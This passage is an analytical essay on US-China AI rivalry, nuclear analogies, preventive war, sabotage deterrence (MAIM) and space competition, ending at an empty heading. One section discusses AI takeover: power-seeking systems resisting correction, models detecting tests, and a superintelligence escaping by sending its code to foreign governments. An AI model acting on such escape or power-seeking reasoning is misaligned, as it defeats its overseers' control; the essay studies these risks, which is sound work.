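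The armed forces adapted a commercial product, much as general staffs used railways that merchants had paid for. Military needs did not determine its design, but armed forces now use it enough that other armies want the same thing. China's leaders have told their forces since at least 2019 to prepare for "intelligentized" warfare. Iran had nothing comparable to Maven, so the war is weak evidence of how AI would affect a war between great powers.

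Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could look at the same models, reach different conclusions about who was stronger, and both go to war expecting to win, as governments did in 1914. Taiwan adds to the danger, because China claims the island and a large share of the world's advanced chips are made there.

### What the companies spend and say

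The Manhattan Project was government-funded, while private investors pay for most AI development. Reuters reported that the largest cloud-computing companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. In China, too, the AI laboratory DeepSeek, whose cheap model startled American investors in January 2025, grew out of a private hedge fund.

American AI companies often worry most about competitors in their own country. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022 because of ChatGPT, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, declared its own three years later because of Google's Gemini.

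Companies mention China much more often when they talk to the government. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called in August 2026 for measures that would "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that companies and officials use such language to resist safety rules. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI said that without it China would win. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it did not become law.

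Abiri's main objection is that deregulation cannot produce a lasting lead. By one comparison, the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Such figures depend heavily on the test, and American companies have kept the lead since. But a lead of months is much shorter than the four-year lead the United States had with the atomic bomb.

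### The story of a race

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best people at most mental tasks. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the December hearing, promised that there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

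Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI at Cambridge, calls the narrative that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "the most dangerous fiction". Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that people linked to the United States have created and promoted almost all of it. Some of them probably believe it, and others may be exaggerating the threat. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology companies that use this narrative in their lobbying to earlier interest groups that had privileged information and gained from hostile policies. They also warn that the narrative could come true, because China may feel forced to race against a country that says it is racing.

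Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion is about a race to superintelligence, and China may still want to compete in AI more broadly. The Chinese government and state media portray the United States as trying to dominate AI and China as winning anyway. Xi told a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo performance. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in talks to fear that China was getting ahead. They expect tighter American controls, which they think will only make Chinese firms more self-sufficient.

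### What is known of China's aims

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of its later policy is about using AI widely. An August 2025 plan aims to have AI devices and software agents in use across more than 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. The state has also invested heavily in making chips at home, including through a fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) that it set up in 2024.

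Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Its leaders do not talk in public as if they were trying to get there first, and they have not imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, which would be odd if the models were seen as decisive weapons.

There are two reasons to be careful with this judgement. Public behaviour can mislead, as it did in 1946, when Gromyko proposed banning the bomb while Stalin was building one. China also has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, and a government that wanted superintelligence but lacked the chips might act much as China does now, developing efficient models, spreading them abroad and building up its own chip industry. Some Chinese executives already talk about superintelligence as a goal. Eddie Wu,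 who runs the technology company Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards it.

If China gets enough chips and still concentrates on applications, the judgement that it does so by preference will look much stronger. For now, that is the best reading of the public evidence, and it counts against the claim that the United States has no choice but to race. A structural realist would answer that American planners cannot rely on China's current aims, which may change as its capabilities grow.

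### What each proposal asks of a rival

In 2026 companies and governments proposed several kinds of restraint. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September, but it covers only the American side. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) On 3 December the White House announced voluntary commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

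On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit that a laboratory can evade unnoticed would not reassure its competitors, let alone a foreign government.

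On the same day as Altman and Brockman, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use that role to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. China belongs to the G20, so this is the only one of the three proposals that could bring China into a wider agreement. Eleven days earlier, Trump had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

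In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on this risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is evidence that senior people in the party take loss of control seriously, but it does not commit the government to anything.

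Xi and Trump have also made promises to each other. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side can check that promise, because nobody outside an army can see whether an officer studied a target for an hour or approved it in a second. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai expect the talks to lean towards trade and export controls, because the two countries' trade negotiators run them.

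| | What it asks | Voluntary? | Can a rival check it? | Does it bind China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | American companies set up safety teams and outside audits | Yes | Auditors can, a foreign government cannot | No |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Laboratories stay below agreed levels of ability | Yes, and only a proposal | Only with access to the models | No |
| Manchester Compact | Governments keep humans in control and accept independent checks | Not yet negotiated | Possibly, if the checks survive the talks | Only if China signs |
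| *Qiushi* essay | Nothing specific | It is a warning | There is nothing to check | No |
| Trump and Xi's promises | Humans in military decisions, a channel for incidents | Yes | Use of the channel, but not the military promise | Politically, not legally |
| American chip controls | Exporters withhold chips | No, they are law | Partly, as the smuggling shows | They restrict China without its consent |

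None of these measures both binds one of the two countries, China or the United States, and lets the other check that it is complying. The only legally binding measure is one that a state imposes on its rival.

### How AI differs from atomic energy

The attempt to control atomic energy failed in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe list several differences between atomic energy and AI, most of which make AI harder to control.

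Private companies develop most AI, whereas states owned the early nuclear industry. To limit AI development, a government therefore has to restrain firms that would like to continue, and those firms can lobby against the limits. Private ownership also has an advantage for international oversight. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community had much more power over companies than over governments, and auditors may find it easier to enter a commercial laboratory than a weapons plant. But France and West Germany set up the High Authority under American protection, and China and the United States have no common protector.

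AI spreads more easily than nuclear weapons. Anyone who has a copy of a trained model can make another in minutes, which is impossible with enriched uranium. Governments have therefore concentrated on controlling chips, which are physical, expensive and made in only a few places. But chips may be no better a bottleneck than uranium was. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will in time let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Controls on chips might still delay this by some years.

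Verification is probably the hardest problem. Inspectors can find a large data centre, since it draws as much electricity as a town, but they cannot tell from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or recommending videos. The equivalent of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would allow only an international authority to run large data centres, which would disrupt much ordinary business. Inspection would also give each side a list of sites to attack, as it would have in 1946.

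Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the strategic value of AI levels off, as that of nuclear weapons does once a state has a secure second strike. A better model may always be worth having, so Waltz's argument that a state can have enough nuclear weapons does not apply to AI, though the superpowers kept building warheads even after they had enough by his standard.

AI has not had a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe note that everyone could see what an atomic bomb did to a city, while the danger of losing control of AI is more theoretical. Statesmen in 1946 seriously considered radical proposals for international control of atomic energy partly because of pictures of the destruction.

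Other differences favour restraint. A government that feared the Soviet bomb had no reason to help the Soviet Union build it safely. But if a Chinese laboratory lost control of a superintelligent system, Americans would suffer too, so each country has a selfish reason to want the other's safety research to succeed. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing safety solutions, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, adds a difficulty that the political scientist Jeffrey Ding found in the nuclear record. Simple safety devices are easy to share, but complex ones require close technical cooperation and trust, because each side risks giving away secrets.

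Hatz also reports that, according to researchers at RAND, an American research organization, Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and later agreement on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable. A limit on AI's abilities would have the opposite effect to the Baruch Plan, because it would stop the leader first and let the follower catch up. China might therefore be more willing to accept it than the Soviet Union was to accept Baruch's terms, but Washington, which wants to stay ahead, would find it harder to offer.

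Full international control of AI looks harder than control of atomic energy did. Narrower cooperation, such as incident warnings and shared safety research, looks easier, and the United States and China have begun to discuss it.

### Two readings of the competition

On the structural reading, anarchy drives the competition and states use companies to pursue it. The United States began restricting chips before the AI boom and has continued under presidents who disagree on most other issues, at a cost to one of its most valuable companies. It tightened the rules in the same week that Trump called Xi "my friend". China has responded as realists would expect, by trying to become self-sufficient. Trade between the two countries does not refute this reading, since French railways kept buying German locomotives until war began in 1914. The leaders' friendliness does not refute it either, because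 they cannot bind their successors.

On the commercial reading, companies drive the competition, and the rivalry between states is mainly an argument they use to get permits or avoid regulation. Investors supply the money, and the firms that fear one another most are close together in California. Washington allows H200 chips to be sold to China in return for a share of the revenue, and it has been slow to act against a suspected smuggler. It has not taken over the AI laboratories, which it would do if it thought they were building the next atomic bomb. Chinese companies give away models that a state preparing for conflict would keep to itself.

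Both readings explain a good deal, and each depends partly on the other. Companies' warnings about China would have been less effective if officials had not already feared it. But without the companies' spending, officials would have much less to fear, and AI would probably develop more slowly.

Several kinds of evidence could help show whether AI development is driven by rivalry between states, as the structural reading holds, or by competition between companies, as the commercial reading holds. If American laboratories slowed down after Chinese ones fell well behind, fear of China was driving them, but if they kept the same pace, they were mostly afraid of one another. A similar test is whether Chinese spending responds to American announcements. Washington's response to a Chinese offer to slow down, with verification by inspectors, would also be evidence. On the structural reading, Washington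 would be tempted to accept but would doubt that the offer could last, while on the commercial reading, the strongest resistance would come from companies with data centres to pay for.

Chip policy offers an earlier test. The current trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the United States relaxes the November rule in return for farm exports, it will have traded some of its lead for economic gain, as it did with the H200. If it keeps the rule and lets the truce fail, that would support the structural reading. One decision would not settle the matter, but the United States will face the same choice each time Nvidia has an older chip to sell.

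## Whether one state could use superintelligence to end the rivalry

How much a chip sale to China matters depends on what the American lead in AI could become. If AI spreads as electricity did, both countries will end up with it and keep competing with better tools. But some people expect that whichever country first builds superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks, will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate the world. Anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, would then give way to hierarchy, and security competition would end because no other state could resist the dominant one.

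If one state used superintelligence to end the rivalry, the result might be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and would control such things as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that kept the peace and otherwise left people alone.

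Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. A good singleton could stop arms races, which separate states find very hard to do. But a bad one would be worse than a bad state, because it would have no rivals to overtake it, no neighbours to show its people a better way to live, and nowhere for them to escape to. With good enough surveillance, it might last for ever.

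### How a lead could become permanent

A lead in AI might grow over time because AI can do AI research, whereas a lead in most technologies shrinks as others copy the leader. A better AI system designs a still better one, which works even faster, and the leader can run thousands of copies at once. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the researchers in a 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. At that speed, a rival one year behind would be as far behind as a country ten years behind is today.

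*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for a lead in superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. Military capability must jump suddenly, since gradual improvement would give other states time to catch up or interfere. The jump must also defeat nuclear deterrence, or the leader still could not risk a war with a nuclear power.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage a state might gain. "Subnuclear dominance" might come from a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure or from much better drones. A state with this advantage could coerce others but would still have to respect their nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that limit, for example by letting the state track every submarine and mobile launcher or stop every missile. Only a strategic monopoly would produce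 a singleton, meaning a single power that no rival could challenge.

The economic route is slower. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to turn capital into labour, so a country's strength would depend more on its chips than on its population. A state whose economy grew several times faster than all others could eventually outspend them combined. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that a coalition of democracies might use AI to win an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the temporary American predominance that began that year.

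### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the others

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a disarming attack would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store of warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could also add decoys to make the problem harder.

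A perfect defence against nuclear weapons looks even harder to build. Missiles can change course at random to evade interceptors, and a country can deliver bombs without missiles. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs past border guards, and a frightened government could try to smuggle in small nuclear weapons. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defence. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers could move them into Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships cannot follow.

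Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it cannot safely invade and has failed to make North Korea give up its nuclear programme. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, which is won by whoever will run the greater risk. A government fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than one trying to extend its power, so even a vastly richer state could not simply give it orders.

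The time it takes to deploy new weapons helps the defender too. Even a brilliant weapon design is of little use until the weapon has been manufactured and forces have trained and held exercises with it. A network of sensors covering the world's oceans would take years to build, and other governments would probably notice. This seems to me the strongest part of the case, because it does not depend on guessing what a superintelligence could invent.

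The argument seems weaker if AI could also automate the factories, or if the decisive weapon were software. Fearon accepts that near-universal mind control would defeat the argument, and that an ability to disable all of an enemy's military communications could be very powerful for a while. The countermeasures are also dangerous. Nuclear weapons hidden in foreign cities, or missiles that nobody can recall after launch, would make the world more frightening even if deterrence held.

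Rendall and colleagues object that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason not to be certain. But Fearon points out that if superintelligence might be able to do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to try to destroy all work on it everywhere, at once. Racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

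Espionage could also shorten a lead. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same Perry World House volume, says the leading AI companies are far from able to stop skilled state hackers from stealing their models. A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model on a large scale, so a lead in computing power may last longer than a lead in ideas.

Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that the only country with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. One reader, who had also investigated the question, put the chance below 10 per cent.

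### From 600,000 polities to fewer than 200

Even if nobody wins the AI race, the world may be heading, more slowly, towards a single authority. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that there were about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, most of them villages or small tribes. Today there are fewer than 200 states. Carneiro (1970) wrote in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* that villages began to join into larger units only around 5000 BC, and that the process then kept accelerating.

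It is hard to say when this trend would reach one. The number fell from 600,000 to 200 in 3,000 years, halving about every 260 years on average. At that rate, getting from 200 to one would take almost 2,000 more years. The number has recently risen, with United Nations membership growing from 51 in 1945 to 193 now, mainly because the European empires and the Soviet Union broke up. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* describes the past 12,000 years as a series of rises and falls with occasional upward sweeps.

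Alexander Wendt argued in 1992 that anarchy is what states make of it, and he later concluded that states would eventually abolish it by forming a world state, meaning a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) guessed that this would take 100 to 200 years, though his argument does not depend on the date.

In the theory, two forces drive states toward a world state. Anarchy pushes them to develop deadlier weapons and copy each other's, which makes war steadily more destructive. People and groups also struggle until others recognize them as equals. States first form a society that accepts each member's right to exist, then a world society that also protects individuals, then a system of collective security, and finally a world state. In *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, a 2015 talk, Wendt added that such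 a state could be quite small. Countries could keep their own taxes, schools and even armies, so long as they used force only with the common authority's permission.

Few scholars agree with Wendt. Shannon (2005) objected in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* that the theory both neglects human choice and relies on it. If a world state needs people to choose it, they can also refuse. Wendt's evidence has also weakened. In the 2015 talk, Wendt cited the growing unity of the European Union and great powers asking for UN approval before using force. Britain voted to leave the EU a year later, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 without UN approval. Wendt allows for setbacks, but a theory that sets no deadline and allows any number of setbacks is almost impossible to refute.

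Carneiro's account of how states formed is less comforting than Wendt's. He thought villages did not merge voluntarily, and *Sociocultural Systems* quotes him on the "demonstrated inability of autonomous political units to relinquish their sovereignty" without strong outside pressure. In most of the mergers behind his count, that pressure was war or the threat of war.

### Why the prospect of dominance could start a war

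A state that expects its rival to become unbeatable has a reason to fight while it still has a chance. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) sets out the logic. War is puzzling because two governments that foresaw the result could agree to it in advance and avoid the destruction. They may fight anyway because of a commitment problem, like the one Washington and Moscow faced in 1946.

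Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in total, and each would suffer losses worth 0.1 in a war, whoever won. If they fought today, each would have a 0.5 chance of winning. One of them is about to build superintelligence, which will cut the other's chance to 0.1.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect half the stake minus its losses from the war, or 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The rising state can expect the same. Together they lose 0.2 by fighting, so both would do better with any lasting split that gave the declining state between 0.4 and 0.6.

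After the shift, the rising state could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so it would concede at most 0.2 to avoid one. It might concede nothing, because the declining state would get only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from fighting. The rising state can sincerely promise 0.5 today, but nobody could make it keep that promise once it was stronger.

| | Declining state gets | Rising state gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.4 | 0.4 |
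| A lasting split, if someone could enforce it | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Peace now, bargaining after the shift | 0 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 |

The declining state therefore attacks, even though both governments fully understand the situation and neither wants war for its own sake. It attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", in Fearon's words, rather than because it fears being attacked. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

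The example assumes that the rising state's concessions before the shift are too short-lived to make up for what the declining state loses afterwards. In Fearon's full model, the rising state can offer the whole stake until the shift. With these numbers, that would prevent war only if at least 40 per cent of the stake's total value over time came before the shift, because the declining state can expect 0.4 from fighting now and would get nothing later. That is possible if the shift is decades away, but if a laboratory is a few months from superintelligence, there is almost no time for compensation. The model therefore implies that war becomes more likely as AI progress speeds up and this period shortens.

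The losses each side would suffer in a war matter just as much. If they were 0.5 for each side, the declining state would expect to gain nothing from fighting and would have no reason to attack. Losses in an all-out nuclear war would be far greater, so the model predicts an attack between the United States and China only if the attacker expects the fighting to stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think a government might expect the fighting to stay limited after a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres.

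The same reasoning applies to Taiwan. Powell (2006) showed that a single mechanism causes both preventive wars and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so whoever controlled it could bargain from a stronger position afterwards, and a promise to stop there would not be very convincing.

A way to make promises binding would remove the reason to attack. Delaney suggests doing this with lie detectors good enough to show whether leaders mean to keep a treaty, or with a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own country dominate others. But a lie detector could not show what the next leader will intend. A rival would have to inspect the AI closely to believe it would refuse, and would also need to know that nobody could retrain it later.

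### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the temptation to attack as a source of stability, with states deterring one another from bidding for dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that looks likely to succeed. Sabotage could escalate from hidden cyberattacks that spoil a model's training to missile strikes on data centres. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

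*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state trying to dominate through AI would give its rivals reason to sabotage the project, which could threaten them either by succeeding or by losing control of its AI. To keep sabotage from escalating, the paper recommends that governments make clear in advance which actions would bring which responses, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside the centres to avoid panic.

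The main objections concern whether the threat is credible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It adds that spies could hardly learn enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious time to attack.

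Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence in an important way. A government that threatens to retaliate against a nuclear attack can wait until the attack comes, and everybody will know when it does. A government relying on MAIM has to strike first, on uncertain evidence, against something that may look like an ordinary commercial product. States have carried out preventive strikes on nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had the bomb. The United States seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, even though China could not yet have answered with nuclear weapons.

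China would also have to be afraid enough to act. The first premise in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is that China expects to be almost powerless if only the United States has superintelligence. China's leaders may not expect that. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, suggests that they might prefer to let the Americans get there first, steal the results and put them to better use. In that case they would want to protect the American laboratories, at least until they had copied the results.

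Sabotage short of bombing is easier to imagine. A cyberattack that corrupted a training run might look like an engineering failure, and its victim might not know whom to blame. But sabotage that works only when nobody can trace it is a poor deterrent, because deterrence depends on the other side knowing who will act and why.

A stable system of mutual sabotage is unlikely for these reasons, but a state might still attack. Rendall and colleagues think a strike would become much more likely if a rival's AI were obviously improving itself rapidly. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

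### Whether the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage and that governments know this. They argue that a country that believes both of these things should not race to build it. Its rivals would have strong reason to attack before the project was finished. Even if they did not attack, the country might lose control of the AI, because control is hardest during the kind of sudden jump in ability that would make the AI decisive. If it kept control, the few people directing the project would have more power than courts or elections could restrain, so a democracy that won the race might not remain a democracy.

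Whether cooperation is possible depends on what governments want most. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side most wants to race while the other holds back, so each is tempted to cheat whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which both sides most want nobody to race, and would race only for fear that the other will. If they are right, reliable inspection should be enough to prevent a race.

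This depends on governments believing in the dangers as well as the rewards. A president who was confident of controlling the AI, avoiding a war and keeping the constitution intact would see a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman may also be too optimistic about inspection. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, but the companies now closest to building superintelligence sell their models to hundreds of millions of people.

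They also assume that states seek security and not dominance for its own sake. Tinnirello, in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, applies offensive realism, a more pessimistic kind of realism, to AI. Bostrom has proposed that superintelligence be developed only for the benefit of all. Offensive realists would expect governments to abandon that principle for fear that a rival would do so first.

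Mearsheimer has long held that no state can dominate the world without clear nuclear superiority over everyone else, because oceans make conquest so difficult. A superintelligence that delivered such superiority would make domination possible. His theory implies that any government able to achieve it would try to, and that others would try to stop it. Fearon doubts that superintelligence would make domination possible. If he is right, even Mearsheimer's theory gives states no reason to go to war over it. But governments act on their beliefs, which can be wrong, as the leaders of 1914 were about how quickly they could win.

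### The AI on top

All of this assumes that the state that builds superintelligence would control it. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI that escaped human control might become the "hierarch", their term for the authority at the top of the new order. They quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". An AI that could defeat the armed forces of every other great power could presumably also defeat those of the country that built it.

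An AI system with the wrong goals would have reasons to gain power and resist correction even if it hated no one, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and impossible to reach once the system has been switched off. Developers cannot yet be sure which goals their training produces, partly because advanced models can often detect when they are being tested. In the 2023 survey, 40 per cent of researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. But Rendall and colleagues quote a review from the same year which found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none.

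Rivalry between states would make it easier for a superintelligence to escape. Governments that feared being second would spend less time on testing, and the machine could play them off against one another. Rendall and colleagues describe the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send copies of its code to foreign governments, with instructions for running them and a promise of help in dominating the world. A weak government that had already lost the race would risk the least by accepting.

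## Rivalry between settlements in space

In 2009 the investor Peter Thiel called outer space "a limitless possibility for escape from world politics". Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor, of the research group Forethought, quote the line in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) and argue that such an escape would be dangerous. Nobody has settled beyond Earth yet, so the only direct evidence on whether rivalry between states would continue there is what states have done in orbit and on the Moon.

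### The race to the Moon

Rivalry produced the first space programmes. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 on a rocket it had designed to carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States. President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after a Soviet cosmonaut became the first person in orbit. In a taped meeting the next year, he told the head of NASA, the American space agency, that the aim was to beat the Soviet Union, and added, "I'm not that interested in space." NASA's share of the federal budget fell from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent by 1975, after the United States had won the race and ended its Moon landings.

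Reaching the Moon did not improve relations between the superpowers. Kennedy suggested a joint expedition to the Moon in September 1963, but it never took place. American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in 1975 because relations had already improved, and four years later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

Satellites did more to ease the rivalry. American spy satellites showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, though some officials had feared hundreds. Both sides could sign the SALT agreement of 1972 because they could count each other's launchers from orbit without asking permission. But planners could also use the photographs to choose targets, the danger that had made inspection so hard to agree on in 1946.

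### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

The superpowers did agree to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Outer Space Treaty* describes how the Cuban missile crisis revived interest in such a ban, and in 1963 a UN resolution urged states not to station nuclear weapons in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, formally the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, made the ban binding.

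Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, no state may appropriate outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way. Article IV forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies. As the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* explains, Article IV also bans military bases, weapons tests and military exercises on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

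These rules allow states to put other weapons in space and to shoot at satellites with rockets from the ground, as Tucker (2021) notes in *Mission*. Nuclear missiles are also allowed to fly through space on their way to a target. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union deployed a missile that could send a warhead part of the way round the Earth in a low orbit. American officials accepted that this did not break the treaty, because the warhead would come down before completing a full orbit.

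No state is known to have broken the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, but states have given up little by complying. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only occasionally, and is harder to maintain and protect than a missile on a submarine. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which froze territorial claims and banned military bases, has also lasted, but there too states had little to gain by cheating. Any party can leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice, and no one has yet found anything on the Moon valuable enough to justify leaving.

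Mining will be the first activity to test Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which bars states from appropriating territory in space, including by occupation. A 2015 American law lets companies own what they extract from the Moon or an asteroid. The United States holds that taking ice from a crater is not a claim to the crater, just as fishing is not a claim to the high seas. But a company with a mine will want others to keep their distance, and a permanent mine with an exclusion zone would look much like occupation.

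### Weapons in and against orbit

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile. Harrison (2021), in *Escalation and Deterrence in the Second Space Age*, says the test roughly doubled the amount of debris in space. The United States shot down its own failing satellite the next year, and India followed with a test in 2019. In November 2021 Russia blew up an old satellite, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their capsules from the debris. In 2022 the United States promised to stop such tests, and more than 150 countries backed a UN resolution calling on others to do the same. Russia and China voted against it.

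Debris from anti-satellite weapons endangers everyone's satellites, including those of the state that made it, so restraint should be easier than in most arms races. Yet states have kept building these weapons. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* reports that the United States wants to be "combat-ready" in space and that France plans "bodyguard satellites" armed with lasers.

America's planned Golden Dome would put interceptors in orbit to hit missiles just after launch. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), from the American think tank FPRI, traces the idea to a 1961 air force programme and finds the new plan much like one from about 35 years ago. FPRI's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) describes China's answer, an orbital bombardment system much like the Soviet one, meant to get around such defences.

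Analysts disagree about whether attack or defence has the advantage in orbit. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that better sensors and more manoeuvrable spacecraft favour the attacker and make conflict more likely. The Space Review published the opposite argument, based on the Prussian strategist Clausewitz, that defence is the stronger form of war in space as elsewhere. Goodman seems closer to the truth about large, expensive satellites on predictable paths, but thousands of small, cheap ones are much harder to destroy unless the attacker uses a nuclear explosion. An interceptor that can hit a missile can probably also hit a satellite or a civilian rocket, so rivals cannot tell whether it is meant for defence or attack.

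### Two lunar programmes

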